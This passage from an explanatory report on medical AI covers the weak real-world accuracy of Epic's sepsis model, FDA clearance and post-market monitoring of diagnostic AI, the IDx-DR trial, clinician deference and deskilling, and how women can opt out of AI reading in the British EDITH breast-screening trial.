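Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its start to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

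Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (6.6%). At a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 843 of these, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It also flagged 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, which gives a specificity of 82.9%. The positive predictive value (PPV) follows from these three figures:

PPV = (sensitivity × sepsis rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × sepsis rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − sepsis rate)]

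PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ [(0.33 × 0.066) + (0.171 × 0.934)] = 0.12

Out of 1,000 patients, about 66 have sepsis. The model flags 22 of them, along with 159 patients who don't have it, so staff must assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Many of the correct alerts came too late to help. Across the whole study, only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

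The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported a further problem. The model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before a patient had received tests or treatment. Its predictions had apparently relied partly on doctors' own suspicions, as reflected in what they ordered. In the image-reading experiments the influence ran the other way, with clinicians following the software.

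*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across the outside studies, including those from Michigan. Some evidence favours the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a before-and-after study in which the odds of a sepsis patient dying in hospital fell by 44% once staff received alerts. But that study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff who are looking for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if the alerts save nobody.

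### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of one fixed formula, and a health system can retrain it on its own patients. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines and procedures. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health organisations still had the old version (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

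They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert level so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
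| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new version performed better at every site than the old one, whose positive predictive values ranged from 7% to 14%. But most of the new version's alerts were still false. Although MetroHealth had the highest AUC, a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

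The sepsis rates in the table exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the laboratory had returned a blood count. Epic advises against using the score that early without that result. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of everyone with sepsis, and the alert could not reliably warn clinicians about them.

Some of the measured accuracy may be circular. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a test for infection. An alert that prompts a doctor to order them can therefore cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case, which makes the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived.

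Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores. Across 198,494 visits its AUC was 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported. But at an alert threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model flagged 21% of visits, and only 11.4% of those patients had sepsis. Under two other standard definitions of sepsis, that share was 6.8% and 5.9%. It never exceeded 50%, however high the team set the threshold. Neither this study nor the one at four health systems measured whether the alerts saved lives.

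### When most alerts are false

A nurse who sees mostly false alarms has reason to take the next one less seriously. If 12% of alerts are right, the chance that ten in a row are false is 0.88 to the power of 10, or about 28%. A nurse who dismisses every alert will be right 88% of the time and will save time for other patients. Staff may come to respond slowly or not at all, even when an alert is right, which is called alert fatigue. It is the opposite of automation bias, in which staff give the software too much weight.

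A low positive predictive value doesn't always lead to alert fatigue. In the invented screening round, only 15% of recalls were correct, yet a real service would still follow up every one. A screening service recalls a woman once and has a definite test to offer her, whereas a sepsis score can cross the alert level repeatedly for the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the number substantially, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

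Whether the alert is worthwhile also depends on what the hospital asks staff to do in response. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in deaths. A quick bedside check of eight patients is therefore worthwhile if it finds one case early, but giving antibiotics to all eight would be much harder to justify.

Neither 2026 study measured how often staff ignored the alerts, so they are evidence that the conditions for alert fatigue exist, but they don't show how common it is. Staff could also rely too much on the same software. At Michigan, the original model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and a nurse who dismisses many of its alerts might still feel reassured when none appears.

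### Who checks laboratory AI in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews commercial cell analysers as medical devices for particular uses. It has approved CellaVision's platform for analysing body fluids, for example, but not for finding malaria parasites. A separate 1988 law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), governs the laboratories, including their staff qualifications, quality control and the accuracy of their test results. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the big public insurance programmes, enforces CLIA.

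Many laboratories also design their own tests. McCarter & English's *Texas District Court Vacates FDA’s Final Rule Expanding Oversight to Laboratory Tests* defines a laboratory-developed test as one that a single laboratory both makes and uses. The FDA had long claimed authority over these tests but generally chose not to use it. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy in stages over four years. Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025, weeks before the first stage was due to begin, a federal judge in Texas struck down the whole rule. The judge held that Congress had given oversight of laboratory testing to CMS, not the FDA, according to Venable's *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s LDT Final Rule* (2025).

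Companies such as Mindray and CellaVision are still subject to device review, because the ruling concerns tests that laboratories develop for themselves. Its effect is less clear if a laboratory writes its own cell-sorting program. The laboratory could argue that the program is part of its test and subject only to CMS oversight, while the FDA could reply that the software is itself a device.

CLIA offers little protection against a bad sepsis alert because the alert, though it uses laboratory results, runs in the hospital's record system after the laboratory has finished its work. Patients therefore depend largely on the hospital to check the alert, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. After the 2021 study, Singh called for more regulatory oversight and for open models that outsiders can test easily.

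### Could a patient know?

A patient could hardly tell from a blood result that AI had helped produce it. A report of 62% neutrophils looks the same whether a scientist sorted the cells at a microscope or approved a program's labels. The patient never meets the scientist, and the doctor who ordered the test may not know how the laboratory works. The sepsis score is even less visible because it runs in the background for adults throughout the hospital, and a patient may notice only that a nurse has come to check on her.

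Panozzo and colleagues describe an exploratory project in which a Pittsburgh medical centre linked stored cell images to patients' electronic records so that doctors could view them. Hospitals could use the same kind of link to show that software had proposed the cell classes.

A patient who knew about these systems would still need the laboratory or hospital to accommodate a refusal. A laboratory could have someone sort her blood cells under a microscope, which is still the reference method, but this requires trained staff. In a survey of American and Canadian laboratories that use CellaVision, one of the main concerns was that new employees trained only on the system were not learning manual microscopy. To honour a refusal of the sepsis score, the hospital would have to exclude her from a program that runs on everyone, and she would lose whatever early warning it gives. She would also have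 to say exactly what she was refusing, because machines were counting blood cells long before laboratories used neural networks.

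## How the United States approves diagnostic AI and watches it afterwards

A patient who can't tell that software helped read her test depends on other people to check it. The FDA reviews commercial software before a company may sell it. After the sale, most of the checking is up to the manufacturer and the hospital, and much of it is voluntary.

### Clearance by similarity and review of a new type

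The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and usually puts diagnostic AI in the middle one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most of these products reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test results to one already legally on sale. For example, Harrison.ai applied on November 28, 2025, to sell Annalise Enterprise, a radiology triage program, and the FDA found it substantially equivalent on March 3, 2026.

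A company whose product resembles nothing on the market can make a De Novo request if the risk is low or moderate. The FDA judges the product on its own evidence. If it grants the request, it creates a new category of device with written conditions, and later companies can seek 510(k) clearance by comparing their products with the first one. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which has the strictest evidence requirements. Of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by June 2024, 924 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and four through premarket approval, according to *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*.

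Showing that a new program is similar to an older one does not show that either helps patients. American radiologists used computer-aided detection for years before large studies found no measurable benefit from it.

### IDx-DR: software that decides without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of American patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR is an AI system that analyses photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, without an eye specialist looking at the photographs. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

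The evidence came from a prospective trial, which recruits patients first and then tests the software on them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. A professional photographer then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes. Experienced graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin used these images to decide who had the disease, without seeing the software's result.

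The table covers the 819 people for whom both the software and the graders gave a result.

| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR detected disease | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| IDx-DR did not | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, are adjusted because the researchers deliberately recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Both published figures exceed the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. But the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target. The software missed 25 people with the disease, though it caught all 16 who had the most advanced form.

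Another 33 people got no result because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. Under the product's instructions, clinics should retest or refer such patients. A clinic that treated "no result" as a negative result would miss more disease than expected from the trial's figures.

An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues think the reference standard explains part of the difference. In the laboratory, experts had judged the same photographs that the software analysed, so disease that didn't show up in them wasn't counted as missed. In the trial, the graders had better images and could see disease that the software's photographs didn't show.

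One limit of the trial is that IDx, which makes the software, conducted it. The authorisation covers only one model of camera, and IDx-DR looks for only one disease, retinopathy. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them to a specialist, because it had flagged them for retinopathy. The FDA therefore requires a warning that the test does not screen for other conditions, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the agency's decision.

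One strength of testing IDx-DR in the clinic is that it also tests the decision the patient gets, because no human reader reviews the software's result before the referral. When software advises a radiologist, the radiologist makes the decision, so a test of the software alone leaves out the radiologist's part in it.

### The evidence behind cleared products

Few companies test the decisions that clinicians make with the software. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reports that, of 717 radiology devices with public documents, 56 (8%) had a test in which people used the software, and 33 (5%) had a prospective test. 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, so a company can instead run its program on stored scans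 with known diagnoses. Such a test would not detect the kind of harm seen in the Nottingham experiment, where readers missed cancers because the program had not marked them.

Results for different groups of patients are also rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Public summaries described participants' demographic characteristics for 31 devices (4.5%) and gave a sample size for fewer than half. Only six devices had a randomised trial. A hospital often can't tell from the summary whether the company tested the device on patients like the hospital's own.

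Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence beyond the summaries. Of the devices authorised by December 5, 2025, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

These counts probably make the evidence look thinner than it is. A summary may leave out a test the company ran. Lunde found registered trials through links on the FDA's pages and published studies through automated searches, which can miss work that doesn't name the product clearly. Some products also need less evidence. Stored scans may be enough to test a program that measures the size of an organ, but they are a poor test of detection software, because its value depends on how clinicians respond to its marks.

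The number of products keeps growing. The FDA updated its AI list on September 4, 2026, according to its *CDRH New* page, and IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, counts 1,614 entries in it. That is 90 more than the count for July 1 given earlier, although the newest decision on the list dates from June 29. The FDA compiles the list partly by searching public summaries for AI-related words, so it may add older products late, and it warns that the list is incomplete.

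### Testing on local patients, and drift

A program that worked on the company's scans may perform worse on a hospital's own. The preview version of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* therefore recommends local acceptance testing. Experts at the hospital agree in advance what performance is good enough, including for particular groups of patients, and then test the program on local data. They can do this on a separate computer system or have a few radiologists use the program first.

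Another method is silent running, in which the program processes the scans of current patients but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. The Mass General Brigham team tested the revised sepsis model this way. This keeps the radiologists' reports independent of the software, so a hospital can fairly compare the two. The test can't show how radiologists will behave once they see the output.

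Software that passed its first test can also get worse later without any change to its code, a problem researchers call drift. For example, a hospital may buy a scanner that produces sharper images or start to serve older patients, and the new scans then no longer resemble the ones the program learned from.

Drift is hard to spot in screening because cancer is rare. Suppose 20 of the 2,500 women a service screens each quarter have cancer, and its software normally catches 90% of cancers. The software should miss about two cancers a quarter, or about four if its sensitivity falls to 80%. But even at 90%, it will miss four or more in about 13% of quarters by chance. The service may also wait up to two years to learn of some misses, when they appear as interval cancers.

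A hospital can detect a change much faster by tracking the share of scans that the software flags. If the software normally flags 10%, or 250 of the 2,500 women, a rise to 325 is far too large to be chance. The hospital still has to find out whether the cause is the software, the scanner or a difference in which women came.

A registry can help by pooling results from many hospitals, so that a hospital with an unusual pattern stands out. The American College of Radiology gives Assess-AI as an example.

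### Planned software updates

The FDA's system is based on the assumption that a device stays largely the same after authorisation, which is less true of software than of physical instruments such as scalpels. A significant change normally requires a new submission. In 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that a company plans in advance. The company files a predetermined change control plan describing what it will modify and how it will test each modification. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. In August 2025 the FDA published final guidance on what a plan for an AI device should contain.

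An update can improve a program and still disrupt a hospital's routine. A service that moved to the newer version of Transpara, for example, would need to recheck its thresholds. The American College of Radiology wants manufacturers to warn customers before a new version is installed, and hospitals to record which version they use.

Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions, and to let manufacturers decide how much monitoring each product needed. The company argued that radiologists readily notice when such software gets worse. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency replied that the true diagnosis may not emerge until after a wrong output has led to a wrong decision. In mammography, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether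 the software's mark is correct.

The Nottingham results support the FDA on this point, since even experienced readers failed to recognise many of the program's misses. The FDA also had evidence that its reviews find problems. Over several years, it had put on hold every application for one type of detection or diagnosis software, each time partly because of faults in the performance tests or their results. Many of those applications came from companies with an earlier authorisation. The agency also cited the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

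### Incident reports and recalls

Manufacturers must report certain harms and malfunctions to the FDA, which collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes the database as a key source for monitoring products on the market. But a problem gets reported only if somebody notices it and connects it with the software. The cause is obvious when a scanner catches fire, but when a radiologist misses a cancer that the software also missed, the case looks like any other missed cancer, and perhaps nobody checks what the software showed.

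Recalls are also uncommon. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%), typically about 1.2 years after authorisation. The lifetime rate could be higher, because many of the devices were new. A recall may only require a company to correct a fault that slows the software, so it does not always mean that the product left the market or that a patient was harmed.

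Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices (30%) had a reported clinical study, compared with about half of AI devices overall. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a separate finding that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. Better testing before sale might prevent some recalls, but the link could have other causes. For example, companies that skip clinical studies may also write worse software. A low recall rate is weak evidence of safety, as is a low number of incident reports, because both depend on someone noticing the errors.

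### What is compulsory in late 2026

The FDA's rules bind the manufacturer. Most of the advice on what a hospital should do is voluntary.

| Organisation | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Review before sale for most diagnostic AI, a quality system, reports of harms and malfunctions | Compulsory for manufacturers |
| FDA | Evidence and risk management over the whole life of an AI product | Draft guidance from January 2025 |
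| American College of Radiology | A supervising group, a list of AI programs in use, local testing, continued monitoring | Voluntary |
| Joint Commission | Local checks, monitoring, confidential reports of AI errors | Voluntary when issued in September 2025 |

The FDA plans to finalise its draft guidance by about October 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Like all FDA guidance, the final version will contain recommendations that do not bind companies. In August the FDA (2026) also asked for views on how to monitor devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. As of June it did not appear to have authorised any such devices.

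The American College of Radiology calls its document an educational tool and says it should not set a legal standard of care. The College still holds the practice and its physicians responsible for the care they give with AI. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, wrote its guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Hospitals did not have to follow the guidance to keep their accreditation.

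Groups disagree about whether the FDA needs more power over products already in use. The Congressional Research Service reports that some think a law written for unchanging devices fits AI badly, while others think the existing law is flexible enough. Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor AI after hospitals start using it. Even with more power over manufacturers, the FDA could still miss a product that works well at most hospitals but badly at one, because that hospital is in the best position to detect the problem.

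### When the reference labels share the AI's mistakes

To measure a program's errors, a hospital needs to know the right answers, and the easiest source to use is the radiologist's final report. But if the radiologist saw the AI's output first, the report partly reflects that output.

Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software flags 90 of them. Readers confirm all 90. Of the other ten cancers, they would find seven on their own but only four after seeing that the software had marked nothing, which is close to the Nottingham result. The hospital then calculates the software's sensitivity by treating the reports as the truth:

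Readers who did not see the output: 90 ÷ (90 + 7) = 92.8%

Readers who saw the output: 90 ÷ (90 + 4) = 95.7%

The true sensitivity is 90%. The more readers defer to the software, the better it looks, because the calculation leaves out cancers that both miss. Deference can also hide drift. If the software gets worse and flags only 80 of the 100 cancers, readers who find 40% of the rest will report 88, and the hospital will calculate a sensitivity of 90.9%. The hospital will then see a drop of about five points when the real drop is ten.

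The Hungarian experiment with school students and knee X-rays, published in November 2026, contains a small example of labels hiding errors. The public database had classed five of the X-rays as healthy, but the panel that regraded them judged that they showed arthritis. The AI had called two of the five healthy, and students had agreed with it 51 times. All of these answers were correct according to the database's labels but wrong according to the panel's.

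If the panel was right, the AI correctly detected arthritis on the other three X-rays, and the database wrongly counted these readings as errors. The database's labels therefore hid two real errors and added three false ones. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI and the database shared a general bias. They did not test labels that people had made with AI help, so their study is not evidence of how often such labels hide mistakes. The panel was also an imperfect standard, because its members often disagreed about the exact grade.

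The program had learned from labels in the same database, which may have made it look more useful than it was. When those labels were counted as the right answers, seeing the program's answer raised the students' accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on the X-rays that the panel could not classify and by 2.5 points on the clear ones. On the unclear X-rays, the program had moved students towards the database's label, though experts could not say whether that label was correct.

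Hospitals can avoid much of the problem by using biopsy results and later diagnoses as the reference, or by having a radiologist re-read a sample of scans without the AI's output. Both cost more than using the existing reports. The graders in the IDx-DR trial also worked without seeing the software's output, and they used separate images.

### When the clinician changes

A hospital could monitor its software perfectly and still miss a decline in the skills of the people who use it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study at four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI to help detect growths. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 before the change and 648 after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 19 doctors were experienced, and a gap this large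 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers thought that regular use of AI had made the doctors less attentive or less motivated when they worked without it. Critics offered other explanations. The centres did many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Nobody randomly assigned patients to have AI or not, so those examined without it after the change may have been less likely to have adenomas. Sánchez calls the finding a signal that needs further research, because it rests on a single before-and-after comparison.

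Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study covered only a few months, a short time to forget something learned over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth and searched less actively when it was off. Habits of attention are probably easier to restore than skill, so a hospital would want to know which had declined.

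AI can increase the number of adenomas a clinic finds even if doctors become worse at finding them without it. In the randomised trial described earlier, AI raised adenoma detection by 14.4 percentage points. If detection rises by that much with AI and falls by 6 points without it, a clinic detects more overall as long as it uses AI in more than about 30% of examinations. The two figures come from different doctors and patients, so this is only an illustration. It also doesn't account for the fact that doctors who search less well on their own may be worse at catching what the software misses.

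Ordinary monitoring would not reveal such a change. The American College of Radiology suggests that practices may track how often radiologists override the AI, but a falling rate could mean either that the software has improved or that radiologists have stopped checking it. The college defines a qualified user as someone who can interpret the images without AI, but its advice on monitoring does not include testing whether users still can. A hospital could test this by switching the software off for a random sample of cases and comparing the results with those from before it adopted the software. To establish whether AI caused any decline, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without it for several months, then test them all without it.

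## The EDITH trial: how a patient opts out of AI in British breast screening

American patients depend mostly on regulators, manufacturers and hospitals to catch the software's mistakes. Women in the British trial EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) can also refuse the software. About 660,000 women at some 30 screening centres are due to take part. The University of Cambridge announced on November 23, 2026, that the trial had started, with Cambridgeshire as the first area (Zhang 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, from the Chinese news agency Xinhua). The government's research funder is paying £10 million for the trial.

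### Three ways to read a mammogram

The researchers randomise clinic days instead of individual women, so a centre handles everyone it screens on a given day in the same way. The public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups of equal size:

- **Double reading:** two human readers assess the images, as they do now.
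- **AI after the first reader:** one human reads the images, and the software takes the place of the second reader.
- **AI triage:** the software scores the images first. One human reads the low-scoring ones and two read the high-scoring ones, and they know what the AI decided.

If there is disagreement about a recall, a third expert or a panel decides. In the triage group, cases with a very high AI score always go to that review. Each centre works in all three ways with a single AI program, which the researchers assign at random. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports five competing programs.

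The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* describes the middle group more softly than the trial registry does. It tells women that AI will look for cancers that the expert might have missed. That is true, but a woman could take it to mean that AI is added to the usual two readers. The registry gives the aim as "replacing the second reader with AI". The sheet does explain further down that women in the AI groups may have only one human reader.

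The May version of the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) said that at least two human experts would make the final decisions about cancer detection, and that the AI was as accurate as a human expert. The current version says only that at least one human will look at every image, and calls the AI "accurate". The new wording is better because in both AI groups a woman can get an all-clear after one person has looked at her mammogram.

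### What would count as success

EDITH's two main outcomes are the rates of cancer detection and recall. The researchers hope to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading does, a target they based on MASAI. They will accept at most two more recalls per 1,000, a limit they set after consulting patient representatives. With about 220,000 women in each group, that would mean at least 220 more cancers found and up to 440 more recalls.

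The observed rise in recalls will have to be well below two per 1,000, because the researchers must also allow for chance. For two groups of *n* women with a recall rate of about *p*, the margin of uncertainty around the difference is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If *p* is 4% and *n* is 220,000, the margin is about 1.2 per 1,000. To rule out a true rise of more than 2 per 1,000, the observed rise would have to be below about 0.8. The real limit is probably lower, since women screened on the same day share readers.

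The cancer target is harder to interpret. If the researchers only need to show that there is some gain, an observed gain of about 0.6 per 1,000 would be enough. But the registry's hypothesis, taken literally, requires them to rule out any gain smaller than 1 per 1,000. For that, they would need to observe a gain of about 1.6, which is more than the 1.4 observed in MASAI.

The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. British services screen women only every three years, so many of these cancers take a long time to appear. If the NHS adopted AI based on the first results, it would not yet know whether single readers had missed cancers that two readers would have found.

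The researchers will also study how readers behave, including the effects of their experience, the length of a batch and the software's threshold. The design allows a better test of deference than MASAI did. In both AI groups, a woman with a low AI score has one human reader. In one group the reader looks before the AI does, and in the other the reader already knows that the score is low. If readers find fewer of the low-scoring cancers when they know the score, the lack of a second reader can't explain the difference.

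The registry doesn't list this comparison, which would detect only a fairly large effect. If 2,000 women in each group have cancer and the software gives 10% of them a low score, each group has 200 such cases, and a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### How to refuse, and when it is too late

Women learn about EDITH from a link in their screening invitation. A woman who doesn't want AI used on her images can:

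- phone or email the screening centre, using the details in the letter
- say so when she makes her appointment
- tell the staff when she attends.

A woman who opts out doesn't have to give a reason, although the researchers would like to hear it. Two NHS experts then read her images without AI, as they do for women in the standard group, and the researchers leave her data out of the results. She misses only whatever the AI might have added, and she is guaranteed two human readers. A woman who doesn't opt out has a one in three chance of being in the standard group, and nobody tells her which group she is in.

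Refusing after the appointment has much less effect. The AI may already have read the images, and the University of Warwick doesn't say how soon a woman must refuse to be sure of stopping it. The researchers will still remove her data from the results, but by then a single reader may have cleared her mammogram knowing that the AI had scored it low, or a high score may have led to her recall. The sheet doesn't offer a new reading by two humans.

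AI can also affect a woman's result before the randomised part begins at her centre. During a short set-up period, two experts read each mammogram as usual, but the AI may read it too, and the experts may take its result into account.

Some women may object more to who handles their images than to the AI. The company CIMAR runs the online system in which the AI reads the mammograms, and may hold confidential patient information for up to 30 days. In May the researchers wrote that they would not share data outside the UK. Under the current sheet, the AI companies and a software supplier may view the data from abroad to check that their products work, but they may not take it out of CIMAR's British system or use it for their own purposes.

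### Why the National Data Opt-out does not stop the AI

People can't use the National Data Opt-out to stop the NHS from using their data for their own care, according to the National Data Guardian, who advises the English health system on confidentiality. A woman who has registered for the opt-out could easily mistakenly think that she has already refused AI.

The EDITH researchers treat the AI's reading of a woman's mammogram as part of her screening, and the collection of her results as research. Opting out stops only the collection of her results, so the AI can still read her mammogram.

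About 5.5% of the population have registered a data opt-out, according to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2025). If the share is the same among the women in EDITH, about 36,000 of them have opted out, and about 24,000 of those will be in an AI group unless they also refuse the AI. The true numbers could be quite different, since the 5.5% isn't specific to women of screening age. The government is reforming the data opt-outs, and members of the public who took part in earlier discussions recommended simpler choices.

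### Why the researchers don't ask each woman first

The registry calls the arrangement "opt-out consent" but gives no reason for it. One likely reason is staff time. If explaining the trial and recording an answer took five minutes per woman, staff would need 55,000 hours for 660,000 women. Another likely reason is that the researchers want to test AI as the NHS would use it, on everyone who attends. Women who sign a consent form may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the results.

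Imperial College London's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Study (AIMS)* (2022), an earlier test of Google's software at London screening centres, told women that the researchers would not collect individual consent because they would use de-identified data. That reason would not work for EDITH, because CIMAR receives confidential information. The AI in AIMS also ran silently, so it could not affect anyone's care, whereas the AI in EDITH can change a woman's result. Both differences strengthen the case for asking her first.

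EDITH needed two kinds of approval. One came in November 2025 from a research ethics committee in Cambridge, which reviewed the trial as a whole. The Health Research Authority's *EDITH* describes the arrangement the committee considered, in which every woman who attends takes part unless she opts out.

The other approval concerned confidentiality. NHS staff normally may not pass on identifiable patient information for research without consent, but section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows exceptions for defined purposes. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, a panel of professionals and lay people that advises on each request, supported EDITH's, and the Health Research Authority approved it. The approval allows the researchers to use the information without asking the women, but it is not evidence that they would have agreed.

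The Confidentiality Advisory Group also looks at how researchers inform the public. Its *March 2025 Sub Committee CAG minutes* (2025) record that it asked the researchers on a different study for wording to explain that they were using patient information without consent, and on what legal basis, along with a contact email address and telephone number. The quality of the notice matters because an opt-out protects only people who know about it.

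### How many women refuse

EDITH has no published opt-out rate yet, but earlier studies suggest that it will be very low. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out in the GEMINI study in Aberdeen. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that 43 women opted out in AIMS and the software read 9,266 cases, which suggests a rate of about 0.5%. The rate in MASAI was 0.2%. At these rates, between about 1,000 and 3,500 of EDITH's 660,000 women would refuse.

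The arrangements differed a good deal, as the table shows. LIBRA was a study in Leeds, described in *The LIBRA Study* (2022), a sheet by Kheiron, which made the software.

| | LIBRA | AIMS | EDITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | Read half of the women's images, in addition to two humans | Read images silently, in addition to two humans | Replaces the second reader or decides how many humans read |
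| Could it affect a woman's result? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How to refuse | Tell staff at the appointment | Phone or use a website | Phone, email, or tell staff when booking or attending |
| Refusal after the appointment | AI reading stands, data left out of the analysis | Possible for three months, data deleted | AI reading may stand, data left out of the results |
| Women who refused | Not known | 43 (about 0.5%) | Not yet known |

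AIMS had the most generous terms for a late refusal, partly because deleting a woman's data left her in almost the same position as if she had refused at the start. That isn't possible in EDITH or LIBRA, where the AI's reading may already have contributed to a recall. EDITH gives women more ways to refuse in advance than LIBRA did, which matters to someone who would rather not raise the subject with the person about to take her mammogram.

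Women do not always get this choice when AI is in routine use. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists chose whether to use AI, and they used it for 260,739 of 463,094 women, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

Low refusal rates could mean that women are happy with AI, don't mind it much, or never read the notice. The National Data Guardian's *NDG annual report 2024-25* (2025) gives some support to the last explanation. It describes tests of public information about NHS data in which many participants had little interest in the subject and were unlikely to read longer material. EDITH's full explanation is behind a link, so some women will probably take part without knowing it.

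The rates also leave out anyone who stayed away from screening because of the AI. Comparing EDITH's three groups won't show how many did, because every woman at a centre gets the same invitation. The researchers could look for a fall in attendance after a centre joins the trial, though attendance can change for other reasons. They plan to record women's reasons for opting out and to interview a few of them.

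### Refusal outside a trial

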